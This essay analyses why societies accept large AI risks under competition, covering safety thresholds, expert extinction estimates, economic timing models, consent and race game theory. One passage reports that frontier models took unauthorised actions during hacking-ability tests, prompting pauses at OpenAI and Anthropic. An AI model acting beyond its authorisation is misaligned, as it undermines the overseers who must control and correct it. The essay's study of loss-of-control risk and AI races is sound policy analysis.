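# Why societies accept large AI risks under competition, and what could lead them to refuse

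## What it means for a society to accept or refuse a risk

Large AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity. Experts mostly worry that people could use very capable AI systems to build weapons or attack infrastructure, or that people could lose control of systems that then act against human intentions and that nobody can correct or stop. By 2026, companies were still building the technology even though some of the plainest warnings about it came from inside those companies.

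The companies concerned are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the most capable AI models. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both, resigned from Anthropic and accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed while still working there. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

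Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, gave commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors as reasons for carrying on despite the risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The risks have not put investors off. Anthropic was preparing a share offering that could value it at close to $2 trillion. OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

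Much of the worry concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with less and less human input. Each generation could arrive sooner than the last, leaving people less time to understand it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing towards this risky and favoured binding rules that might slow every company down. He also argued that making later AI safe will require more powerful AI, which is a reason to keep developing it.

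Many people took a more cynical view of Hubinger's post, reading it as fear marketing ahead of the share sale, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Marketing may explain some of the talk, but it poorly explains the rest, because influential researchers outside the company have given similar numbers for years. So the puzzle remains, and making progress on it requires some vocabulary.

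### Decision, default and imposition

People can live with a risk without anyone having agreed to it. It helps to separate three cases.

A society can accept a risk by explicit decision, as Britain did at Canvey Island on the Thames, where people live around large industrial installations. *Reducing risks, protecting people*, the 2001 account of how Britain's Health and Safety Executive reaches its decisions, reports that Parliament discussed the danger and that, after improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. Identifiable people examined the danger and accepted it when they could have refused, and voters knew whom to blame if the decision was wrong.

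A society accepts a risk by default when it bears the risk without deciding to, because nobody with the power to stop it does so. The spread of the motor car is a fair example. Yearly road deaths grew as families separately bought millions of cars, and no legislature considered beforehand whether driving was worth that many deaths.

A risk is imposed when one party chooses it and another bears it. HSE gives the example of a landlord who endangers tenants by skipping a cheap safety check on a gas heater. The average risk of death from gas in Great Britain was only about 1 in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, but HSE still took firm enforcement action against such landlords. Whether people will accept a risk evidently depends on who chose it and for whom, as well as on its size.

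The risks of frontier AI are partly accepted explicitly, partly accepted by default and partly imposed. A board that approves a new training run explicitly accepts the risk, at least on the company's behalf. A government that could intervene but doesn't is accepting it by default. People in a country with no frontier developer and no influence over those abroad have it imposed on them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three anonymous rounds. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with those risks to developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this mismatch gives the responsible parties the wrong incentives.

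### Measuring what people accept

Researchers have two classic ways of finding out how much risk a society accepts: watch what it does, or ask.

In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr studied which risks society accepts by watching what people do. He assumed that a society arrives by trial and error at a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity, so he could infer its preferences from accident statistics. Economists call this method revealed preference. People still cite two of his conclusions. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks, such as those of a sport, roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, such as those of the electricity supply. The risk people would accept also seemed to rise with about the third power of the benefit, so they would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

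Starr's numbers did not hold up well when Otway and Cohen (1975) went back to his data in *Revealed Preferences*. Part of the evidence for the cubic rule was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more, but Starr had counted the whole wage as payment for danger. Once Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour as pay for ordinary work, the relation was close to a straight line. The curve for involuntary risks rested on four points, one of which (natural hazards) had no measured benefit. Without that point, the best fit was a sixth power. Starr also valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, though another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control matter to people, but they doubted that anyone could put a figure like 1,000 on the difference they make.

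A deeper objection is that the statistics may not show which risks people are willing to accept. Otway and Cohen point out that people made their past choices on imperfect information, and that accident records show actual risks, while people respond to perceived ones. The problem is worse when a risk arises by default, without anyone deciding to accept it, or is imposed on people who had no say. That people live with such a risk is no evidence that they are willing to. A revealed-preference analyst looking at the AI investment of 2026 would have to conclude that society has accepted a possible catastrophe, which is the point in dispute.

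In a 1978 study that founded the stated-preference approach to risk, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate thirty activities and technologies, including nuclear power and motor vehicles, for risk, benefit, and qualities such as how voluntary, new and controllable the danger was. Respondents thought the current risk of many of the activities was too high, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the pattern in how people rated the qualities. Dread was the sense that a hazard is catastrophic, deadly and out of one's control. Americans who answered much the same questions nearly forty years later ranked the hazards in almost the same order, with dread counting for more than before.

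An AI catastrophe would be new, involuntary, hard to control and about as dreadful as a hazard can be, so the 1978 findings suggest that people would tolerate very little risk of one.

In a survey, people can call a risk unacceptable without giving up the product, paying a higher bill or losing a job, and they may know little about the technology. It is also unclear how a regulator should use a high score for dread, which cannot be converted into a speed limit or a sum of money. Spending on AI and use of it suggest acceptance, while surveys suggest that the public is becoming more negative about it. Neither result alone is enough to show consent or refusal.

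### A safety limit and a 10% estimate

Regulators have to make decisions before this argument is settled, so some have set numerical thresholds. HSE sorts risks into three bands. A person's risk of death is "broadly acceptable" if it is below about 1 in a million a year. It is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". Between those levels, it is tolerable if those responsible keep it as low as is reasonably practicable. In 2024, Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, still used the same two figures for people living off site (*Risk-informed regulatory decision-making*).

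Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction over ten years comes to about 1% a year if spread evenly. Extinction kills everyone, so each person's risk of death from this cause is also about 1 in 100 a year. That is about 100 times HSE's upper limit, and Hubinger gave 10% as a lower bound. HSE also notes that the risk of death from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 a year, so on Hubinger's figure AI would roughly double the average person's chance of dying in a given year.

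A 1% risk also exceeds the limits for accidents with many victims. HSE treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year, and 1% is about fifty times that. For nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more, ONR's limit is 1 in 100,000 a year, and 1% is a thousand times that. HSE and ONR drew up these limits for single industrial activities and nuclear sites, not for an accident that kills everybody.

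The comparison is weaker than the multiples suggest, partly because it leaves out benefits. HSE rules out risks in the top band whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons, but it developed its bands for chemical plants and power stations. A technology that cured major diseases might lower the background risk of death as well as add to it, much as electricity kills a few people every year and saves many more. How large a benefit would justify a given risk is a hard question for economists.

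HSE also describes its limits as guidelines that "rarely bite", because public concern usually decides the matter first. It adds that what is tolerable may differ in peace or war. A government that believes it is in an AI race may reason as governments do in wartime.

ONR's limits come from a regulator that can shut a plant down, while Hubinger's number is one employee's opinion, which no regulator has to act on. ONR also defines tolerating a risk as living with it to secure certain benefits, "with the confidence that it is being properly controlled". If an estimate comes with an admission that nobody has a plan for control, the risk fails that test at almost any percentage.

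The 10% is the weakest part of the comparison, though. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails because many valves have failed, but there are no past superintelligences to count. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer who has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". The guesses cover almost the whole range. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thinks doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that after Hubinger's post, Hinton told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable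 estimate".

These estimates differ in the outcomes and time spans they cover. Some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. Hubinger's figure covers a decade, while Axios lists the others without any date. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues questioned thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. Their estimates include less severe outcomes than Hubinger's, since a catastrophe could be a million deaths, or a loss of $100 billion with no deaths.

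Surveys of larger groups give lower figures. In a poll of 2,778 AI researchers, published in early 2024, half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticisms of the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part because some questions told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that people keen to be heard were more likely to answer, and only about one in seven of those invited responded. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is worth knowing whether researchers in the field are worried. That seems right, but Dietterich also seems right that few respondents had done a careful risk analysis. The survey is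 therefore good evidence that the worry is common, though only weak evidence for any particular number.

The risk from AI would have to be below about 0.1% per decade to fall within HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI at roughly 3% this century. Spread evenly over the remaining years, that is about 4 in 10,000 a year, or four times the limit. So someone can think Hubinger is far too pessimistic and still put the risk from AI above what Britain tolerates from a chemical works. LeCun may well be confident that the risk is below the limit, but most of the others in this dispute are not.

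### The range of refusals

Refusal here means a binding decision to forgo, delay or slow a technology because of its risks, even if society loses something as a result. It can range from a modest delay to a total ban.

A ban is the bluntest form of refusal. Britain outlawed the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 because exposure was so hard to control. The Health and Safety Executive says such bans are relatively few. Bans can also be narrow. British potteries may not use glazes with raw lead, but they may use low-solubility lead glazes, so the trade continued. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence is similarly narrow, since it would leave less capable AI legal. However, the potteries had a good substitute, and developers seeking superintelligence may not think they have one.

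A pause halts some or all frontier development for a set time or until a condition is met. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions during tests of hacking ability. These were nominally pauses, but nothing bound the companies to them, and Nolan reports that both were said to be working on more powerful models at the same time.

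Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Pacing sacrifices less than a pause, but it is harder to define because someone has to decide how fast is too fast.

The last form is to permit an activity only after it has been proved safe, as with nuclear power. Operating a reactor in Britain requires a site licence with 36 conditions, and breaking any of them is a crime that can lead to prison. The operator must produce a safety case, a set of documents demonstrating that the plant is safe. It must also take every further precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. For high risks, the Office for Nuclear Regulation uses a factor of ten as its starting point, so the operator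 may decline a precaution only if it costs more than about ten times what the safety gain is worth. Some old stores of hazardous material keep running even though they exceed the limits, because shutting them would not make them safer.

Under licensing, unlike the other forms, society refuses a risk by default. A reactor stays switched off unless its operator first proves that it is safe. With a ban, a pause or a pacing rule, someone has to impose the restriction, so if nobody acts, a developer may go ahead and the public accepts the risk.

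## How much danger a society without rivals would accept

The risk that competition adds is the difference between the risk a society takes and the risk it would choose without rivals. To work out what it would choose, it helps to imagine what economists call a social planner, a single decision-maker who controls all AI development and wants what is best for everyone. A planner might still accept a lot of danger, because AI could make people far richer and help them live much longer.

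### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) has the planner decide only how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Running it makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, but each year of use carries a chance δ that humanity dies out.

After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). People get well-being u(c) from consumption, and being dead counts as zero. The planner therefore chooses T to maximize e^(−δT) × u(c).

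Suppose the planner runs the AI for one more year. Consumption rises by a fraction g, which adds g × c × u′(c) to well-being, where u′(c) is the value of one extra unit of consumption. Against that, there is a chance δ of losing everything, which costs δ × u(c). The planner carries on while the gain exceeds the loss, and stops when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the right side is 10. A year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so the planner runs the AI until the left side rises from 6 to 10.

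How long that takes depends on how fast extra money loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life is then 6 plus the natural logarithm of c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. It reaches 10 when c is e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth a year, that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%.

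If γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds only half as much utility as the one before. The value of a year of life is now 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 1.57. The planner therefore stops after about 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. Jones reports the same figures for both cases, and for a γ of 3 he reports 2.4 years and a 2% risk. The same calculation gives about 8 years and 8% for a γ of 1.5.

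The answer varies so much because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would improve it by only a sixth. A planner would be foolish to accept a large risk of extinction for that gain. With logarithmic utility there is no ceiling, so a planner offered infinite wealth would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, and notes that much of the economics literature assumes a γ above 1. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar view with a model of AI takeover. If nobody can eliminate the risk of extinction, their planner may prefer not to build the technology, unless well-being has no upper limit.

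The result is just as sensitive to δ. At 2% a year, the right side of the equation is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ. Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up". Hubinger's estimate is also about 1% a year, but nobody can confidently tell 1% from 2%. In the logarithmic case, the planner would run the AI for 40 years at 1% and never switch it on at 2%.

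The planner starts only if yearly growth is more than six times the yearly risk. Under this rule, 0.06% of extra growth would justify a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the British limit. So a planner who expects 10% growth can accept far more danger than a safety regulator would, even if both value life equally.

Jones chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt, though the United States has averaged only about 2% a year for 150 years. In the later *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the tasks AI cannot yet do will hold back growth until it can do nearly all of them, while the dangers may come sooner. If growth reached only 5% and the risk stayed at 1%, the planner would again refuse to start.

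### Longer lives

Developers promise wealth, but they also hope that AI will cure diseases and slow ageing, so Jones built a second model in which AI can cut death rates too. In this model, all the danger comes when the planner switches the AI on, and the planner does so if the danger is below some cutoff. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate either stays the same or halves.

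| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

For a γ of 2 or 3, infinite wealth barely changes the cutoff, but halving the death rate raises it to more than a quarter. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units." The planner accepts a chance of dying now in return for a lower chance of dying later, and extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does. Most of the effect comes from discounting. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year, and by another 1% because people might die. Halving the death rate lowers the total from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a lifetime of the same quality worth a third more, enough by itself to justify a 25% risk of losing it.

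The case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on the medical advances AI could bring, and it assumes people wouldn't get them another way. Jones compares having AI now with never having it, but concedes that it may be better to delay until safety research has lowered the risk, which a planner without rivals could do.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting to build superintelligence also leads to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day. He argues that building superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. His conclusion surprised many readers because he had spent much of his earlier career warning about extinction.

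The simplest version of the calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. That holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cutoff would be 33%.

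Few people would take that bet, and Bostrom doesn't suggest that anyone should take it immediately if waiting helps. In the fuller model, safety research reduces the risk every year while people go on dying of other causes. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the remaining risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before launch, m₁ is the chance afterwards, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, which is one death in 40 years. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, the planner launches once the risk is down to about 19%. If it removes half the risk each year, the planner holds out for about 3%. A planner who starts with a 50% risk waits 9.4 years in the first case and 3.9 in the second.

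The 2.5% annual death rate overstates the harm of waiting. The formula treats everyone as equally likely to die in any year, but people with an average of 40 years left mostly die towards the end of that period. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, in a world of eight billion people, is a little under 0.8% a year. With that rate in the formula and safety improving by 10% a year, the planner should launch only if the risk is below about 6%, not 19%. Someone who put the risk at 10% would then wait several years instead of launching at once.

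In most of the many variations Bostrom tries, the best delay before launch is a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and safety research makes slow progress. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the delay, but can shorten it if life after launch would be much better than life now. Aversion to gambling with one's life also lengthens the delay. An anti-ageing breakthrough from ordinary medicine could lengthen it a great deal, because more people could then live to benefit from a later launch.

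The timing of the delay also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system and can test it, so the planner should hurry to that point and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This assumes that a system powerful enough to be worth studying is safe to keep in a laboratory, and if it isn't, much of the danger comes before the pause.

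A society could also slow down along the way. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models one regulator and one AI developer, with a cap on the danger in any month and a limit on how late each advance may arrive. The developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original path of development some months behind schedule. Computing power in the model quadruples every year, so a developer that starts a year late can do the same research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving more for safety.

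In Gan's scenario, the regulator's temporary cap cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The model limits how long the cap lasts only because a rival might otherwise catch up. Without a rival, the regulator could keep the cap for as long as safety research needed.

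### Paying for safety

A planner could also spend money to reduce the danger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks what share of national income should go to making it safer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those it infected. American regulators value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

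In the baseline case, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. None of these figures counts future people. Including one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending in the baseline case from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

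However, the large figures don't fit Jones's own value of life. Jones values removing all of the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% a year for ten years would total 158% of a year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. The model seems to measure income in ten-year blocks and the value of life in single years, which would make the return on safety spending look about ten times as large as it is.

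Spending about 1% of GDP on safety can still be justified, depending on how large the danger is. Ten years at 1% costs a tenth of a year's GDP. On Jones's values, that is worth paying if it removes about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Under the baseline assumptions it would remove about a thirtieth, which isn't enough. If the risk were Hubinger's 10%, the same spending would remove ten times as much risk and be worth about four times its cost.

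In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year and said the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Someone who puts the danger at several percent can accept that claim without relying on the model, but at 1% they would need better evidence that the spending reduces the danger.

### Who gains, and who else counts

These models add everyone's gains and losses together, which hides large differences between people. In Jones's model, people with low incomes should be more willing to accept risk, because extra money benefits them more. Bostrom says people who are old, sick or miserable should also be more willing, and that a society which gives priority to the worst off should therefore move faster on AI.

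Under Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch superintelligence can differ greatly from person to person. If safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, someone so ill that they have a one-in-five chance of dying each year should want to launch at any risk below about 65%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring, so waiting another year doesn't reduce their life expectancy. They should want to wait as long as safety is still improving, unless life after the launch would be much better as well as longer.

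The argument about the worst off also assumes that they would receive the benefits. Everyone faces the risk of extinction, but a treatment for ageing might reach rich countries decades before poor ones, and the profits would go first to the companies' owners. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and individuals might gain more than others but sets the matter aside. If the poor would wait a long time for their share, they have much less reason to want an early launch.

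Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) cites an earlier, deliberately cautious estimate by Bostrom that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. Waiting a year means losing about 62 million lives. If never being born is as bad as dying, the wait is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 160 million. On this view, a planner should accept almost no risk that more time could remove.

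Many people reject the premise that failing to create someone is as bad as killing them. Bostrom, replying to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, defended examining the narrower approach separately, as one part of a fuller ethics. Another reply in the discussion was that voters and governments usually care little about people who might live thousands of years from now, or even about foreigners alive today. That may describe politics accurately, but it doesn't justify ignoring these people.

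Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley offer a better reason for leaving distant generations out of government policy. If those generations count in full, people today would have to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and a democratic government cannot ask that of its voters. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Häggström has also come to see the distant future as "an impractical detour", because the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act.

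Counting future people can even raise the acceptable risk. Jones notes that if AI would double every future lifespan, someone who simply adds up years of life should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction, because a half chance of twice as many years breaks even. This holds only if the choice is now or never. If humanity could have the same longevity fifty years later at a far lower risk, someone who cares about all future generations should wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which Bostrom attributes to Binder (2021), argues that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take larger ones.

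Jones raises another doubt about summing individual welfare. The models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. Many people think the risk of extinction is much worse, because extinction also ends families, cultures and everything people hoped to leave behind. A planner who agreed would choose lower cutoffs than any in the table.

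### Consent

Häggström's main objection is that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at risk. In his example, you are in a taxi with two members of your family when a drawbridge ahead starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström thinks the heads of AI companies have an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver, because they don't know the odds, are risking eight billion lives, and haven't asked the people they are endangering.

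Bostrom could answer that surgery is a better comparison, because the passengers in this story are healthy, whereas humanity is already dying. But surgeons need a patient's consent even when an operation is plainly in the patient's interest, so the comparison supports Häggström on consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. The paper also measures people's interests by the length and quality of their lives, rather than by what they want. Häggström suspects that most people offered a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse would think the offer absurd.

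Those people might be wrong about their own interests, since, as Bostrom notes, what people say they want can reflect mistaken beliefs. But correcting their mistakes on their behalf is paternalism, and the argument for overruling them is weak when it rests on a guess about 1,400-year lifespans. Bostrom notes that people may also care about others. Grandparents might prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while children might prefer an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he expects such wishes to roughly cancel out.

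Consent to AI risk can't require every person's agreement, the way medical treatment requires the patient's. Häggström accepts that such a rule would amount to a ban on superintelligence and would have stopped much of the technological progress that made people rich. It would also let one healthy person block a treatment that millions of dying people want. Häggström therefore asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, after campaigns that put AI risk at the centre and with voters who understand it. A majority could still impose the risk on everyone else, but this standard is much higher than the present one, under which a few companies decide.

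Consenting to one risk doesn't mean consenting to the next, either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction we would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson's own is 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. People would have to vote on the whole course of development, and a planner with no rivals could halt development until they had.

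## Why competitors take more risk than any of them wants

A planner without rivals could stop and wait for a vote, but a developer that stops may only hand the lead to a competitor that continues. Economists study such problems with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It can explain how competitors all end up taking a risk that none of them wants, though the outcome depends largely on how bad they think a disaster would be.

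### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to work carefully or hastily. A hasty developer always beats a careful one, and they split the prize if both work the same way. The chance of disaster is 2% if both are careful and 10% if either is hasty. A disaster destroys the prize, and each developer also loses D, whoever caused it.

If both developers are careful, each has a 98% chance of getting 50 and a 2% chance of losing D. With D at 200, each can expect 49 − 4 = 45. A developer that hurries while its rival is careful can expect 90 − 20 = 70. The same method gives the rest of the table.

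| Developer's choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if D = 200 | Payoff if D = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 45 | 37 |
| Hasty | Careful | 70 | 30 |
| Careful | Hasty | −20 | −60 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 25 | −15 |

When D is 200, each developer does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. It gets 70 instead of 45 if the rival is careful, and 25 instead of −20 if the rival hurries. Both therefore hurry and get 25 each, although they would have got 45 each if both had been careful, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who owned both companies would have chosen careful work and a 2% risk, so competition raises the risk from 2% to 10%.

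When D is 600, a developer does better to be careful if its rival is careful, but to hurry if its rival hurries, because the danger is then 10% whatever it does and hurrying wins it a share of the prize. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. If both developers are careful, neither has a reason to change, but they can also get stuck in a race in which each loses 15 on average.

The change comes at a D of about 512, where 49 − 0.02D equals 90 − 0.1D. Both developers have to believe the damage would be that bad. If one thinks D is only 200, it will hurry regardless, and the other should then hurry too.

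Even a shared belief isn't enough, because neither developer knows what the other will do. Greater fear of disaster reduces how much a developer needs to trust its rival, but doesn't create that trust. With D at 600, a developer should be careful only if it is at least 87% sure that its rival will be. That threshold falls to 54% at 1,000 and 27% at 2,000.

### Which game is AI?

Researchers disagree about which game best describes competition over AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which both would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the contest a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game. They argue that the assumptions that motivate a country to race for superintelligence, such as its decisive military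 value, also imply that the race is extremely dangerous.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is closer to this view than its title suggests. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all important work. In the paper's model, countries race when they think the advantage of being first outweighs the risks of hurrying. If they think the risks are greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

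*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, shows how likely doom must be for the race to be an assurance game. If doom would be k times as bad as winning would be good, and a joint pause has no downside, the chance of doom must be above 1 / (1 + k). This threshold is 10%, the low end of Hubinger's estimate, if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

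One reader of the post replied that for a leader, winning could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who valued that as much as they feared doom would have a k of 1, which puts the line at 50%.

The post was partly an answer to Hunter Ash, who had argued that holding back makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because a rival who secretly built an obedient AI would win outright and leave no way to retaliate. The philosophy teacher replies that the fear of losing doesn't change where the line falls. That is also true in the worked game, where a developer with a careful rival chooses between payoffs of 37 and 30 and doesn't lose the race either way. But the fear does affect how much trust a developer needs. If losing to a hasty rival lowered a developer's payoff by 100, instead of by nothing, a developer with D at 600 would have to be 95% sure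 that its rival will be careful, up from 87%. Ash is therefore right that the fear of losing makes restraint harder, but wrong about the kind of game.

Developers may even race when they expect to lose by it. With D at 500, the worked game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer can expect −5 from the race, but being careful while the other hurries would be worth −50. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gets the same result from a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Each extra firm shifts resources towards speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet. A disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so, as Dziuda told the University of Chicago, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

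This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. A single firm also has more influence in this model than in the worked game. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In the worked game, a careful developer loses because the only choices are careful and hasty.

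### Skill, safety and enmity

Real competitors also differ in ability. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives each team a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and lets it choose a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The variable μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is small, a mediocre team can win by dropping its precautions.

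Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. That costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

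s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams would raise it to 80%. If the two teams disliked each other half as much, it would fall to zero.

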